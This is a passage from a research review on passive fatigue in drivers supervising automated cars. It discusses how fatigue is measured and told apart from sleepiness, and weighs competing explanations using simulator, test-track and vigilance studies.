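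The drivers' own reports were less clear. As with the sleepiness ratings, engagement fell after both drives, and the difference between the drives was not statistically significant (p = .09). On a five-point scale, engagement went from 3.61 at the start to 3.03 after automation and 3.23 after manual driving. Distress rose by about the same amount after both. The researchers suggest that people may not have been fully aware of how drowsy automation had made them, but that assumes the physical measures were detecting drowsiness.

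Automation did not make people worse at spotting badly parked cars. They got about 99% right in both drives. They responded slightly faster with automation, but only for the first 20 minutes, and the difference was not significant in any single ten-minute period. The researchers think the task may have been too easy. They cite a 40-minute comparison by Greenlee and colleagues in which hazard detection declined in both kinds of drive, but only people in the automated car became worse at telling hazards from harmless cars and raised more false alarms.

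Time had a clear effect in Oldenburg. On a short reaction test, drivers averaged 307 milliseconds before they started and 323 after their first hour, and the second hour added almost nothing. The researchers combined the two kinds of drive in this analysis, so the result does not show whether an hour of watching slowed people more than an hour of steering.

### How to isolate monitoring

All of these experiments compare people who drive with people who supervise an automated car. Supervising differs from riding as a passenger, who has no more to do and may see the same road for just as long, but is not responsible for noticing when something goes wrong.

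A better experiment would therefore compare people who have to monitor the automated car with passengers who are told, truthfully, that they have no duties. If both groups lost the same amount of engagement, inactivity or the length of the drive would be enough to explain the loss. If the monitors lost more, monitoring itself would be the likely cause. None of the driving experiments described so far included such passengers.

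The manual drivers and the monitors also need to see the same road for the same length of time. One way to do this is to record each manual drive and play it back to someone who has to watch for the same hazards. Repeating the comparison on dull and varied roads would show how much monotony adds to fatigue.

Researchers should rate fatigue several times before anyone takes back control, without interrupting the drive. UDV, the German insurers' accident research organisation, did this by having trained assessors rate drivers' tiredness at regular intervals during a long automated drive, using signs such as yawning, eye movements and how long their eyelids stayed closed. But these are mainly signs of sleepiness, so an observer could easily miss someone who is wide awake but has lost all interest. For a fair test of braking, people in the automated car would also need to use the pedals as often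 as the manual drivers do.

### Varying the reliability

Another approach is to have everyone supervise the automation and vary how often it makes mistakes. If people tire because they rarely have to intervene, their engagement should fall more when the automation is more reliable.

Wohleber et al. (2019), in *Vigilance and Automation*, did vary reliability while measuring fatigue, though with drones instead of cars. In the study, 131 students supervised four simulated drones for two hours. The automation counted symbols on images and picked out enemy tanks, and the student had to confirm or change each recommendation. The recommendations were correct 60% of the time for about half of the students and 86.7% of the time for the others.

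Engagement fell steeply, by 1.31 standard deviations, but the researchers reported no difference between the two levels of reliability. Distress did not change significantly in either group. However, the less reliable automation made the work feel more demanding (40 versus 32 on a scale of 100) and made people worry more.

This is weaker evidence than it seems against the idea that reliable automation is especially tiring, because neither group could simply trust the machine. Even the better system was wrong about 16 times in two hours, compared with about 48 times for the worse one. The task was also more light, repetitive work than passive monitoring, since the students had to click on every recommendation, right or wrong, and had other jobs, such as answering radio calls and reporting unidentified aircraft.

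The size of the fall in engagement does not show that automation caused it either. *The Impact Of Automation Reliability And Operator Fatigue On Performance And Reliance*, an earlier report of what appears to be the same experiment, treats the decline in engagement and performance as evidence that the mission induced passive fatigue. But no group did the work without automation. The students also answered the first questionnaire before about an hour of training and the second after the two-hour mission, so three hours of any undemanding computer work might have had a similar effect.

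Wohleber et al. conclude that passive fatigue may affect people who have routine tasks to do, provided the session is long enough. If so, people can develop it without being idle, and the rarity of interventions matters less than Desmond and Hancock's definition suggests. To test that in a car, researchers would have to compare two systems far more reliable than these, such as one that fails once an hour and one that never fails, and give the drivers no other tasks.

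## How can passive fatigue be measured and told apart from sleepiness?

Sleepiness depends mainly on time awake and time of day, and neither changes much during a 50-minute drive. If a driver becomes much drowsier in that time, the drive has either produced a new state, such as passive fatigue, or revealed a need for sleep the driver already had.

Passive fatigue and sleepiness are hard to tell apart because most measures detect only low alertness, which both cause. Time of day does not distinguish them either, since Chong and Baldwin conclude that the body clock also influences active and passive fatigue. Some researchers use one word for both states. Meteier, Favre and colleagues (2024) use "sleepiness" to mean passive fatigue in *Classification of driver fatigue in conditionally automated driving using physiological signals*.

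### Questionnaires

The DSSQ helps separate passive from active fatigue but has no score for sleepiness. Its engagement score includes energy, which is also lower in people who have slept badly, so a low score could come from passive fatigue or poor sleep.

Daydreaming can also lower the engagement score, because one of the engagement questions is about mind-wandering (McWilliams and Ward, 2021). *Underload on the Road*, their review of 20 articles on supervising automated cars, found that 11 attributed drivers' loss of vigilance to passive fatigue, mind-wandering or both, often on the basis of similar results.

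People rate their own sleepiness on the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, but a dull drive can raise the rating, and so can a short night's sleep. Meteier and colleagues had 63 young drivers take two automated drives of up to 30 minutes, one in a city and one on a monotonous country road. They had asked about half the drivers to sleep less than six hours the night before, and the rest to sleep at least seven.

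On a ten-point version of the scale, the short sleepers averaged 6.04 and the others 4.77. The half-hour country drive, past trees and rocks, raised the average from 5.05 to 5.95, while the city drive made no significant difference. A driver who reports a 6 may therefore have slept too little or may have just finished a drive like the country one.

Meteier and colleagues did not find that the country road affected short sleepers significantly more than other participants, as it should have if it had only exposed an existing need for sleep. This is some evidence that monotony does more than expose sleepiness, but with only about 30 people in each group, they could easily have missed a difference.

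Researchers can also compare how tired people feel with how drowsy they look. Zhao's July 2026 thesis, *Understanding the role of driver fatigue in takeover performance*, did this during a 40-minute automated drive. Both ratings rose, but they were only weakly correlated, so the drivers who felt most tired were often not the ones who looked drowsiest. This could mean that fatigue and drowsiness are separate states, but two imperfect measures of the same state can also correlate weakly, especially when one comes from the driver and the other from an observer.

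A single spoken question is quick enough to ask during a drive. Zhang and colleagues, for example, had drivers rate their fatigue from 1 to 5 every ten minutes. But McWilliams and Ward warn that such questions may give an underloaded person something to think about.

### Responses to probe signals

A probe is a light, sound or vibration that the driver must answer by pressing a button. Each probe gives a response time immediately, but researchers need to average many response times to see a trend.

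In a motorway study that McWilliams and Ward review, drivers responded to vibrations more slowly with partial automation than when driving manually, and more slowly still in the second half of the automated drive. Other probes have worked less well. Responses did not slow consistently when drivers had to tell two signals apart, and did not slow significantly when they had to watch for a certain billboard or for red cars. This may be because frequent or difficult probes keep people busy enough to prevent underload. Using more probes makes the measurement more precise, but it may also relieve the fatigue that researchers want to measure.

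Probes measure alertness but don't identify why it is low, since people who are short of sleep also respond slowly. A test before the drive helps distinguish the two, because a sleep-deprived driver is likely to be slow already, while someone who develops passive fatigue should start at normal speed and slow down later.

### Eyelids, blinks and pupils

A camera can measure how much of the time a driver's eyes are closed and update the figure every few seconds. Eye closure is one of the more direct signs of sleepiness, but a rested driver who has lost interest may keep their eyes open.

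Researchers disagree about whether passive fatigue shows in the face. *Understanding mental fatigue and its detection* describes it as causing sleepiness without typical symptoms such as yawning. But *Asleep at the automated wheel* (Vogelpohl, Kühn and colleagues, 2019) observed 60 drivers for an hour, in five-minute blocks, and found visible signs. According to *Predicting Driver Fatigue in Automated Driving with Explainability* (2021), drivers of the automated car looked tired 5 to 25 minutes sooner than sleep-deprived people driving manually. If automation can make people look as tired as sleep loss does, an observer cannot tell from a driver's face which one is the cause.

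McWilliams and Ward found that researchers had linked longer and more frequent blinks to both passive fatigue and mind-wandering, so blinks alone may not distinguish them. *Understanding mental fatigue and its detection* associates slower blinks with active fatigue and less dilated pupils with passive fatigue, which might help to tell the two types of fatigue apart. However, pupils also respond to light, which changes constantly on a real road.

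### Heart rate

The heart tends to beat more slowly, and with more variation in the time between beats, when the body is at rest. Heart rate can change within seconds, but researchers need a longer recording to measure its variability, and they disagree about how long it should be. The studies that Meteier and colleagues reviewed used anything from two seconds to 15 minutes.

A slow heart rate may help distinguish passive fatigue from mind-wandering. McWilliams and Ward note that heart rate tends to fall during automated driving, whereas studies outside driving have associated mind-wandering with a faster heart rate. But a slow heart rate does not distinguish passive fatigue from sleepiness or from sitting comfortably.

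Heart-rate variability does not separate the kinds of fatigue well either. Zhang and colleagues estimated it from the pulse and found that it tended to increase in both their demanding drive and their monotonous one. Meteier and colleagues found that a short night had no significant overall effect on heart-rate variability or on skin conductance, which changes with sweating. Their short sleepers had lost only a little sleep, so losing more might have had an effect.

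### Brain waves and blood supply

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the head, and researchers can calculate the strength of that activity in different frequency bands every few seconds. They measure alpha waves, which tend to strengthen as attention falls, as well as slower theta waves (4 to 8 cycles per second) and faster beta waves (about 14 to 30).

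Figalová, Bieg and colleagues (2023), in *Fatigue and mental underload further pronounced in L3 conditionally automated driving*, recorded 23 people in a real car on a test track. Each person took three 17-minute rides, in an order that varied between people. In one ride they drove manually, and in another they had to supervise the automation constantly and step in if it failed. In the third, the researchers told them the car would warn them in advance if they had to step in.

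Compared with manual driving, the ride with advance warning produced stronger alpha waves, weaker theta waves, a lower workload, and sleepiness ratings 0.83 points higher. The ride with constant supervision did not differ significantly from manual driving on any of these measures. This is some evidence against the idea that monitoring causes the fatigue, because the signs of low alertness appeared when people had to monitor the least. However, 17 minutes may be too short for constant supervision to tire anyone, and 23 people are too few to detect small differences.

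Figalová and colleagues treated the weaker theta waves as a sign of low workload, whereas Zhang and colleagues treat theta as a sign of fatigue. Zhang's group divides beta power by the sum of theta and alpha power, so a higher ratio should mean a more engaged driver.

This ratio separates active from passive fatigue most clearly. It rose from 0.973 to 1.157 as drivers in the demanding drive went from no fatigue to moderate fatigue, but fell from 0.806 to 0.761 as drivers in the monotonous drive went from moderate to severe fatigue. These opposite changes suggest that active and passive fatigue are different processes rather than two intensities of the same one.

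But the experiment had only 11 drivers, and the ratio fell only slightly. It also had no sleep-deprived group, and the ratio might well fall in anyone who is nodding off. Zhang and colleagues used eye closure and yawning to decide when a driver's fatigue had worsened, so their "severe passive fatigue" may include a good deal of sleepiness.

The direction of the changes also varies between studies. *Understanding mental fatigue and its detection* associates passive fatigue with weaker alpha waves towards the back of the head, while Figalová and colleagues found stronger ones at the front. In *Psychophysiology of Monotonous Driving, Fatigue and Sleepiness in Train and Non-Professional Drivers*, higher fatigue and sleepiness scores went with weaker theta, alpha and beta waves. An alpha reading alone is therefore weak evidence of a driver's state.

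Researchers can also use ultrasound to measure how fast blood flows through the arteries that feed the brain. This flow responds a few seconds later than the brain's electrical activity. In laboratory vigilance tasks, it tends to slow as people detect fewer signals, a decline known as the vigilance decrement. But sleep loss also makes people miss signals, so slower flow would not show whether passive fatigue or sleepiness was responsible.

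Zhang and colleagues measured blood oxygen by shining near-infrared light through drivers' foreheads. The amount of haemoglobin without oxygen rose as drivers became moderately tired in the demanding drive, while the changes in the monotonous drive were weaker. The measure may help identify active fatigue, but it is not much use for recognising passive fatigue because the signal is weak.

### Programs that detect tired drivers

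Since no single signal is enough, engineers train programs to look for patterns across several. Meteier and colleagues report that their program could tell short sleepers from normal sleepers with 99% accuracy, even though sleep loss had no significant overall effect on the heart and skin measures when they tested each separately.

The way they tested the program probably explains much of this. They cut each recording into as many as 30 segments and split these at random between the training and test data, so segments from the same person could end up in both. Because each person belonged to only one sleep group, the program could get the right answer by recognising the person.

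The scores fit this explanation. When the researchers kept each drive whole, the program scored 0.71, where 1 is perfect. It scored 0.84 with two segments per drive, 0.95 with ten and 0.99 with 30. The researchers also tested whether the program could tell the beginning of the country drive from the end. Recognising the person would not help with this task, and the program's best score was 0.73.

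*Multimodal Deep Learning for Driver Monitoring* (Rahman, 2025) avoided this problem by testing programs on people who were not in the training data. But its drowsiness data came from 79 people who drove at 10 a.m. after a normal night and at 3 a.m. after about 24 hours awake. A program trained on these recordings learns to recognise the effects of a night without sleep. Even if it did so perfectly, it could still classify a rested driver who had lost all interest in the road as alert.

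### Fifty minutes with nothing else to do

Coyne and colleagues combined several of these measures in a simulator experiment published in February 2026. They compared a baseline period of manual driving, automated driving with a memory task, and 50 minutes of automated driving with no other task. The memory task was the N-back, in which people follow a series of items and say whether each one matches the item a set number of places earlier.

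People reported more fatigue after the 50 minutes than at baseline or while doing the memory task. Their heart rate fell and became more variable, they blinked more often, and beta waves made up a smaller share of their brain activity. Of these people, 80% showed signs of sleepiness and almost half had to make an effort to stay awake.

The comparison with manual driving does not isolate the effect of automation. A baseline is usually short and comes first, when people are fresh. If this one was, people would probably have been more tired after the 50 minutes even if they had steered all the way. Figalová and colleagues avoided this problem by varying the order of equally long rides, but their rides were much shorter.

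Comparing the two automated conditions is more useful because the car drives itself in both. The comparison suggests that people become more tired when they have nothing else to do. But it too depends on the drives being equally long and their order being varied, since a short drive with a memory task would be less tiring than almost any 50-minute activity. It also can't show which kind of tiredness the memory task prevented, because the task could interest a bored driver or keep a sleepy one awake.

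Coyne and colleagues say that fatigue can be distinguished from drowsiness, yet most people in their experiment showed signs of sleepiness by the end. This does not refute the distinction, because one drive can cause both states. But they cannot attribute the slower heartbeat, more frequent blinking and reduced beta activity to passive fatigue alone, because people struggling to stay awake might show the same changes.

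The 20% of participants who showed no signs of sleepiness are the most informative. If their fatigue rose as much as everyone else's, and their heart rate and brain activity changed in the same way, that would be good evidence that passive fatigue is a separate state from sleepiness. Sleepiness would be enough to explain these changes if they occurred only in the sleepy participants.

Coyne and colleagues interpret the fatigue as a failure of self-regulation, meaning that people failed to keep themselves alert when the task no longer did so. Coyne adds in his thesis that fatigue came in repeated peaks with brief recoveries between them. This pattern could come from repeatedly fighting off sleep or from interest that comes and goes. Either way, a single reading taken during a recovery may miss a driver's fatigue.

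### Why steady lane keeping can mislead

Researchers often judge driving by how much the car's position in its lane varies. After a driver takes over from automation, a steady position can mean that the driver is steering carefully or hardly steering at all. A car on a straight road without wind needs few corrections, so it may stay in its lane for some time even if the driver is paying little attention. That may be why the students in Saxby and colleagues' study kept a steadier lane position after automation than after driving in gusts, but braked later.

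Two recent theses found nearly the opposite. In *Driver Behaviour in Level 3 Automated Vehicles*, Khan (2025) reports that fatigue made steering less stable after a takeover request but did not delay the takeover. Zhao found that higher fatigue scores went with rougher control after a takeover (a correlation of about .49), while reaction times were much less sensitive. But Zhao's scores came from a program trained to match observers' ratings, so they may reflect visible drowsiness more than felt fatigue.

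The results may differ because of when the researchers measured steering. Khan and Zhao measured it during the takeover, when drivers had to start controlling the car again. Saxby and colleagues measured lane keeping later, on a quiet stretch of road. A fairer test of alertness is how quickly and accurately a driver corrects a sudden push to the car, because the driver must notice the push and respond.

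### Reading one driver's scores

Suppose a woman sleeps for eight hours, arrives at 10 a.m. and supervises an automated car for 50 minutes. The second column of the table gives her results, and the other two give results she might have had with active fatigue or after four hours' sleep. All the numbers are invented and are not cut-offs for diagnosis.

| Measure | Her result | With active fatigue | After a short night |
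|---|---|---|---|
| Change in task engagement (standard deviations) | −1.1 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| Change in distress (standard deviations) | 0.0 | +0.9 | +0.2 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 20 | 75 | 35 |
| Karolinska sleepiness, before and after (1 to 9) | 3, then 5 | 3, then 4 | 7, then 8 |
| Response to probes, before and after (seconds) | 0.35, then 0.45 | 0.35, then 0.40 | 0.45, then 0.60 |
| Time with eyes closed, last ten minutes | 4% | 3% | 15% |

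Her results suggest passive fatigue. She lost a lot of engagement but did not become distressed, and she found the work easy, so active fatigue is unlikely. She had also slept well, felt alert and responded quickly before the drive, and kept her eyes open during it, which is evidence against sleepiness. The loss of engagement does not rule out sleepiness, because a short night could cause that too.

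Monotony may have raised her sleepiness rating from 3 to 5, as on Meteier and colleagues' country road, or the drive may have exposed a mild need for sleep. To check, researchers could ask her to lie down in a dark room after the drive and time how long she takes to fall asleep, as sleep clinics do. If she fell asleep within five minutes, at least part of her apparent passive fatigue would be sleepiness. If she lay awake, passive fatigue would be the better explanation.

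The hardest case would be a driver who started with a sleepiness rating of 7 and lost 1.1 standard deviations of engagement while finding the work easy. She might well have both passive fatigue and a need for sleep, and we could not tell from these scores how much each contributed.

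## Why would a person with little to do become fatigued?

Steering through gusts of wind for an hour is tiring because it is hard work. Watching a car steer itself takes almost no physical effort, and researchers have offered four main explanations for why it might still be tiring. These explanations make different predictions about what happens when the task gets harder, so researchers can test them.

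### Four explanations

One explanation is low arousal, in which the person is not stimulated enough to stay alert. As Mishler and Chen (2023) describe it in *Boring But Demanding*, arousal falls when signals are rare and the task is monotonous, and performance falls with it. A related explanation is that people rely on outside events to keep their attention on a task, so their thoughts drift when little happens. Mishler and Chen cite research in which heart rate and breathing declined during a long watch as performance got worse.

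Joel Warm, Raja Parasuraman and Gerald Matthews argued in 2008 that monitoring is continuous, hard mental work, even though a person in front of a screen may look idle. In their account, attention draws on limited resources, and a long watch depletes them.

Mark Young and Neville Stanton proposed in 2002 that attentional capacity temporarily shrinks to fit an easy task. Solís-Marcos, Galvao-Carmona and Kircher (2017) explain in *Reduced Attention Allocation during Short Periods of Partially Automated Driving* that, under this theory, a driver supervising an automated car would have less attention available without having used any up. Capacity could shrink within minutes, so the theory explains poor performance after a short automated drive better than it explains fatigue that builds up over an hour.

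The last explanation is that people withdraw effort. Peter Hancock and Warm argued in 1989 that people feel discomfort when they struggle to match their effort to a task, which can happen when the task demands too little or too much. The psychologist Robert Hockey related effort to goals. When a task is demanding, people may try harder to keep up their performance, which Hockey calls strain, or accept a lower standard and ease off, which he calls disengagement. Someone watching a machine has the goal of catching its failures. If the machine never fails, nothing reminds them of that goal, and it gradually motivates them less.

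| Explanation | Why performance falls during a quiet watch | What should happen if the task gets harder |
|---|---|---|
| Low arousal | The person gets too little stimulation to stay alert | Performance improves, unless the task becomes hard enough to overload the person |
| Depletion | Continuous attention uses up a limited supply | Performance gets worse, because the task needs more of what is running out |
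| Shrinking capacity | Capacity contracts to fit the easy task | Performance suffers if the change is sudden, then recovers as capacity grows |
| Effort withdrawal | The goal loses its hold, so the person tries less hard | Performance improves once the person notices that the task needs more effort |

These explanations come partly from the same researchers. Warm helped write both the 1989 effort theory and the 2008 case for depletion, and he and Matthews helped write up the van experiments.

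Some definitions of passive fatigue include one of the explanations for it. McWilliams and Ward define it as the depletion of attentional resources by a task with low demands. Anyone who uses that definition assumes that depletion is the cause, when the experiments are supposed to test whether it is.

### Straight roads and curves

A 2002 simulator study by Matthews and Desmond compared how fatigue affects driving on straight roads and on curves. According to a summary by Saxby and colleagues, fatigued drivers had a larger heading error on the straight sections but not on the curves, even though the curves were harder to drive.

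If fatigue had depleted the drivers' attention, they should have had the most trouble on the curves, where they needed more of it. A driver with enough attention left for a curve should also have enough for a straight road.

The proposed explanation is that the straight sections looked easy, so drivers put in less effort than they needed to there and tried harder on the curves. Two other findings support this. Fatigued drivers reported less task-focused coping, and they made fewer small steering movements on the straight sections.

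The study is evidence against depletion, but effort withdrawal isn't the only other explanation that fits. A curve might also rouse a drowsy driver, as the low-arousal explanation predicts, or capacity might grow again as soon as the road gets harder. The lack of an effect on curves may also have a simpler explanation: everyone has to keep correcting the steering there, which could make a difference between fresh and tired drivers harder to detect.

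It is also unclear how far the result applies to people supervising automation. Matthews and Desmond did not try to separate active from passive fatigue, and they measured performance while the drivers were steering. The study shows that tired people do badly when a task looks easy, but not that an easy task made them tired.

The van experiment did involve automation, and Saxby and colleagues thought its results fitted effort withdrawal, because the least demanding drive impaired braking the most. But they called this explanation tentative and did not rule out depletion of resources. Everyone met the van on the same flat, straight road, so they could not check whether a harder final drive would have lengthened or shortened the delay in braking. Depletion predicts that a winding road would lengthen the delay after automation, while effort withdrawal predicts that it would shorten it.

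The slow braking is consistent with the effort theory, even though an emergency is very demanding and should make people try hard. Drivers can see a curve coming and increase their effort before they reach it. They had no warning of the van, so those who had let their effort drop had no time to raise it.

### Drivers who said they were still trying

Another difficulty for the effort theory is that the students who supervised Saxby and colleagues' automated car said they had tried as hard as ordinary drivers.

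These students did not fit Hockey's description of disengagement either. According to Saxby and colleagues, Hockey holds that reducing effort leads to distress but not fatigue. These students showed the reverse, becoming less engaged but no more distressed.

Saxby and colleagues suggested that the theory could still hold, because people in the windy and automated drives might both have been in the state Hockey calls strain, but with the task supporting them to different degrees. Each gust pushed the car off course, which reminded the driver to steer, while students in the automated car had to keep reminding themselves to watch. They could sincerely intend to watch, let their attention lapse, and still say afterwards that they had tried.

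This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test. If effort can drop without people noticing, reports of trying less would support the theory, but reports of trying just as hard would not count against it. Researchers would need a measure of effort that does not rely on self-report. In manual driving they can use small steering movements, but someone supervising a fully automated car does not steer.

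Another option is to offer a reward, because people who respond faster as soon as they have something to gain probably had attention to spare. Chong and Baldwin cite a vigilance experiment in which rewarding good performance improved it and kept people engaged for longer. They also cite a driving study in which drivers took longer to feel fatigued and kept better control of the car when a system turned the drive into a game and rewarded good driving. Both results favour effort withdrawal over depletion, but the people in the driving study were steering, not supervising automation.

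Saxby and colleagues expected participants to report less task-focused coping and more avoidance, but did not find these changes. They cite research that did find them in people who watched for rare signals in laboratory vigilance tasks. The results may differ because those tasks are more unpleasant than watching two diamonds in a simulator.

### Is watching for rare signals hard work?

All the explanations except depletion assume that monitoring is easy. Many vigilance researchers, however, think that watching for rare signals is difficult and stressful, and therefore not a case of underload.

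Research on the vigilance decrement began with Norman Mackworth's studies of radar operators in the 1940s. According to McWilliams and Ward, detection declines mostly in the first 15 minutes of a watch and then levels off over the next 30 to 90 minutes. Later researchers found that people rated vigilance tasks as high in workload and reported stress afterwards.

Mishler and Chen review evidence that harder tasks produce larger declines. The decline is usually larger when people have to compare what they see with something in memory than when they can see the difference directly, such as a difference in colour. In experiments by Helton and Russell, people watched for the letter O among Ds and mirror-image Ds. Their detection declined more when they also did a task that loaded their memory.

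The depletion theory predicts these results. They are harder to explain with the low-arousal theory, because a second task should have made the session more stimulating. The effort theory could explain them if people respond to an exhausting task by making less effort, but it predicts them less directly.

However, looking for an O among Ds is not much like supervising a car. Cabrall et al. (2016) found little overlap between the classic vigilance decrement and the tasks used to study vigilance in driving, and major differences in instructions and conditions between simulators and real roads. The laboratory results show that monitoring can be hard work, but we can't conclude from them that supervising a car usually is.

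### Watching for badly stopped cars

In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles* (2018), Eric Greenlee, Patricia DeLucia and David Newton had people watch for hazards during a 40-minute drive in a simulated automated car. People detected fewer hazards and responded more slowly as the drive went on, and they found the task demanding and distressing.

Everyone in that experiment did an automated drive, so the decline could have come from either high demand or boredom. In a second experiment, published in 2019, the same researchers varied how demanding the monitoring was. Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) describes the task, in which sixty licensed drivers had to distinguish vehicles that had stopped safely at intersections from those that had stopped dangerously and were intruding into their lane. The automation could not detect the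 dangerous ones, and the drivers did not have to use the wheel or pedals.

Mishler and Chen varied how often events occurred and how predictable a hazard's location was. Drivers did worse when events came more often and hazard locations were less predictable. Rice University reports that accuracy dropped by 7% to 21% over the 40 minutes, and that even in the first ten minutes the success rate was at best close to 88%.

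Mishler and Chen take the experiment as evidence that overload is the likely reason for the vigilance decrement in partially automated driving. Detecting fewer hazards in a harder task is weak evidence of depletion, because the task is harder from the first minute, before anything has run out. A steeper decline in performance over time is better evidence, and Mishler and Chen do cite the experiment among those in which more demanding tasks led to larger declines.

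The poor performance at the start is a separate problem, because drivers who got at least one judgement in eight wrong in the first ten minutes had had little time to become fatigued. They may have found the vehicles hard to judge, in which case some of the missed hazards reflect the difficulty of the task more than the driver's state.

Another possibility, which DeLucia suggested in Rice University's announcement, is that people get used to the car doing the driving and become complacent. However, the drivers were told to find hazards that the automation could not detect, so they had little reason to rely on it.

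The experiment's design may also have made monitoring more demanding than usual. The drivers had to judge one stopped vehicle after another, whereas someone supervising a reliable car on a motorway may not have to make a comparable decision for hours. The experiment shows that monitoring an automated car can be demanding, but not how demanding it is on an ordinary journey.

In Greenlee, Delucia and Newton's *Driver Vigilance Decrement is More Severe During Automated Driving than Manual Driving* (2024), the comparison that *Mind the road* cites, only the people in the automated car became worse at telling hazards from harmless vehicles. This result is harder to reconcile with depletion.

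The manual drivers had to steer as well as watch, yet they did better. If both activities drew on one limited supply of attention, these drivers should have exhausted it sooner. Depletion could explain why steering did no harm if steering and spotting hazards use separate resources, or if practised drivers steer with hardly any attention, but neither possibility would explain why steering seems to have helped. Low arousal and effort withdrawal can both explain that, because steering is stimulating and keeps reminding drivers of what they are supposed to be doing.

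### Adding questions to the drive

Mishler and Chen tested whether underload or overload better explains this fatigue by giving people an extra task. Their 117 participants, mostly young adults, watched a 45-minute video of a partially automated drive and had to respond whenever one of the cars passing in the opposite lane crossed the centre line.

One group did nothing else. Another also answered occasional general-knowledge questions, and a third had to look around the scene to answer questions about driving and the road.

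If underload caused the decline in vigilance, both kinds of question should have reduced it, and the road questions should have helped more because they involved people in the drive. If depletion caused the decline, both kinds should have made it worse, especially the road questions, because they needed the same visual attention as the search for hazards.

The general-knowledge questions reduced the decline compared with both other conditions. It is hard to explain this by depletion alone, or the weaker result for the road questions by underload alone. Mishler and Chen concluded that both depletion and disengagement contribute.

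Depletion is not the only possible explanation for these results. The road questions may have made people more alert but also drawn their eyes to the wrong part of the screen. Two tasks can require someone to look in different places in the first minute, before any mental resource has had time to run out. Showing depletion would require evidence that the road questions did more harm as the drive went on.

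The kind of extra task also seems to matter. In Mishler and Chen's review, the tasks that helped were mostly brief and occasional and did not overlap with the main task. Harmful tasks tended to be continuous, load people's memory and overlap with the main task. In one air traffic control experiment, having people click on each aircraft as it entered the airspace prevented the vigilance decrement. Clicking gives people something to do and directs their attention to each new aircraft, while hardly making the job more intellectually demanding.

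The amount of demand may therefore be the wrong thing to measure. Holding letters in memory and clicking on aircraft both add work, but only the clicking helps people do their task.

### When is monitoring demanding?

One way to reconcile these findings is to say that monitoring can be easy or hard. The workload might depend on how difficult it is to see a failure and how strictly the person has to watch for one.

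The low workload in Saxby and colleagues' diamond task and the high workload in Greenlee and colleagues' search for hazards fit this idea. But the experiments also differed in how often people had to make decisions. The diamonds never changed, so Saxby's students had no failures to judge. Greenlee's drivers had to keep distinguishing dangerous vehicles from safe ones.

Solís-Marcos and colleagues found a partial counterexample. They told drivers that the partial automation was not fully reliable and that they must always monitor it. The car occasionally drifted slightly within its lane, which was probably less obvious than a diamond turning into an arrow. Drivers still rated the automated drives as less mentally demanding than the manual ones. But each drive lasted only about five minutes, and strict monitoring might become more demanding over a longer drive.

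The evidence for the effect of strictness comes from the test-track experiment by Figalová and colleagues. Workload was significantly lower than in manual driving only when people knew the car would warn them. The car and track were the same, so this is a better comparison than one between separate laboratories.

If workload varies this much with the kind of monitoring, averaging across many situations might show no overall effect. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants and found no significant difference in workload between manual and partially automated driving. Individual studies had found lower, higher or unchanged workload. The researchers in one study that found an increase attributed it to the demands of supervising the system for a long time.

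But the average may also hide disagreement about how to measure workload. Vasta and Biondi combined questionnaires, physiological measures and performance on side tasks. They took slower or less accurate responses to a standard detection task as a sign of higher workload, but they report that Biondi and other researchers had earlier interpreted worse detection during automated driving as a sign of lower workload. If researchers can interpret the same result in opposite ways, an average close to zero does not show that automation leaves workload unchanged.

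The reconciliation is still a reasonable account of workload, but it explains less well why people lose interest. Engagement fell sharply in Saxby and colleagues' undemanding task, but Greenlee's drivers also had trouble staying engaged in a demanding one. In the drone experiment by Wohleber et al., the less reliable automation made the work more demanding, but the researchers reported no difference in how much engagement fell. People therefore seem to lose engagement even when their workload isn't low.

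In both driving tasks, people could do little about what happened on the road. Saxby and colleagues note that engagement tends to fall when a task is monotonous and gives people little active control, and that people stay more engaged when they can control a task's demands. If so, passive fatigue might come from having little control, whether the watching is easy or hard. Making the task more demanding would then help only if it also gave people more control.

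Researchers have not yet tested these ideas properly. An experiment could give everyone the same automated drive but vary whether failures are obvious or subtle, and whether participants must watch constantly or are promised a warning. If the reconciliation is right, subtle failures and constant watching should raise workload. If lack of control is what matters, engagement should fall in all four conditions.

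### Attention after five minutes

Brain recordings can show whether automation changes attention before people have had time to become fatigued. Solís-Marcos and colleagues used event-related potentials, the brain's electrical responses to a particular event, averaged over many repetitions.

They measured two parts of the response to a sound. The N1 is a negative peak about a tenth of a second after the sound and reflects early perception. The P3 is a positive peak about three tenths of a second after the sound. Researchers associate the P3 with working out what the sound means, and often take a larger one to mean that the person gave the sound more attention.

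Twenty young adults each took six simulated drives, three manual and three partially automated, at different speeds. They heard a tone every second and pressed a button on the steering wheel whenever it was the higher of two pitches, which happened one time in five.

Automation reduced drivers' ratings of mental demand (partial eta squared .29) and the size of the P3 (.245). It had no significant effect on the N1 or on ratings of sleepiness. Drivers responded to the tones just as quickly and accurately with automation as without it, getting over 98% right in every condition.

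The brain's response to the tones got smaller even though the main task became easier. This is surprising because in other studies, making the main task easier has led to larger brain responses to a side task, presumably because people have attention to spare.

Depletion probably doesn't explain a difference that appears in five minutes of easier driving. Low arousal is also doubtful because the drivers did not report feeling sleepier, although the sleepiness question may have missed a small change. Solís-Marcos and colleagues thought either attentional capacity had shrunk or people had put in less effort, but they could not tell which. They also acknowledged finding no sign in the drivers' performance that a smaller P3 made drivers less able to respond.

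The direction of the P3 result is open to interpretation. Vasta and Biondi take larger responses in this kind of task to mean that workload is lower and more resources are available. By that reasoning, the automated drives were more demanding, which contradicts the drivers' own ratings.

Over the six drives, which together lasted more than half an hour, the P3 became smaller and drivers felt sleepier. The automated drives were evenly spread across the session, so they do not explain this trend. Response times improved until the fourth drive, perhaps with practice, and then got slightly worse.

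Solís-Marcos and colleagues analysed the effects of automation and time separately, and kept the drives short to prevent fatigue from building up. Their results suggest that automation reduces attention almost immediately and that a long session reduces it further. They do not suggest that people tire faster when supervising automation.

Young and Stanton's evidence that capacity shrinks also came from short drives, of about ten minutes. Their drivers did a visual side task, and the more the car did for them, the more time they spent looking at the task per correct response. Young and Stanton took this as a sign that the drivers' attention had become less efficient. But the longer glances might only mean that drivers with little else to do were not in a hurry.

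A change that appears within minutes might also disappear within minutes once people have to drive again. The delay in Saxby and colleagues' experiment was still present two and a half minutes after drivers took over. If shrinking capacity caused the delay, capacity must take at least that long to recover. Otherwise, something longer-lasting must have caused it, such as fatigue or unfamiliarity with the brake.

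### Does the brain run out of resources?

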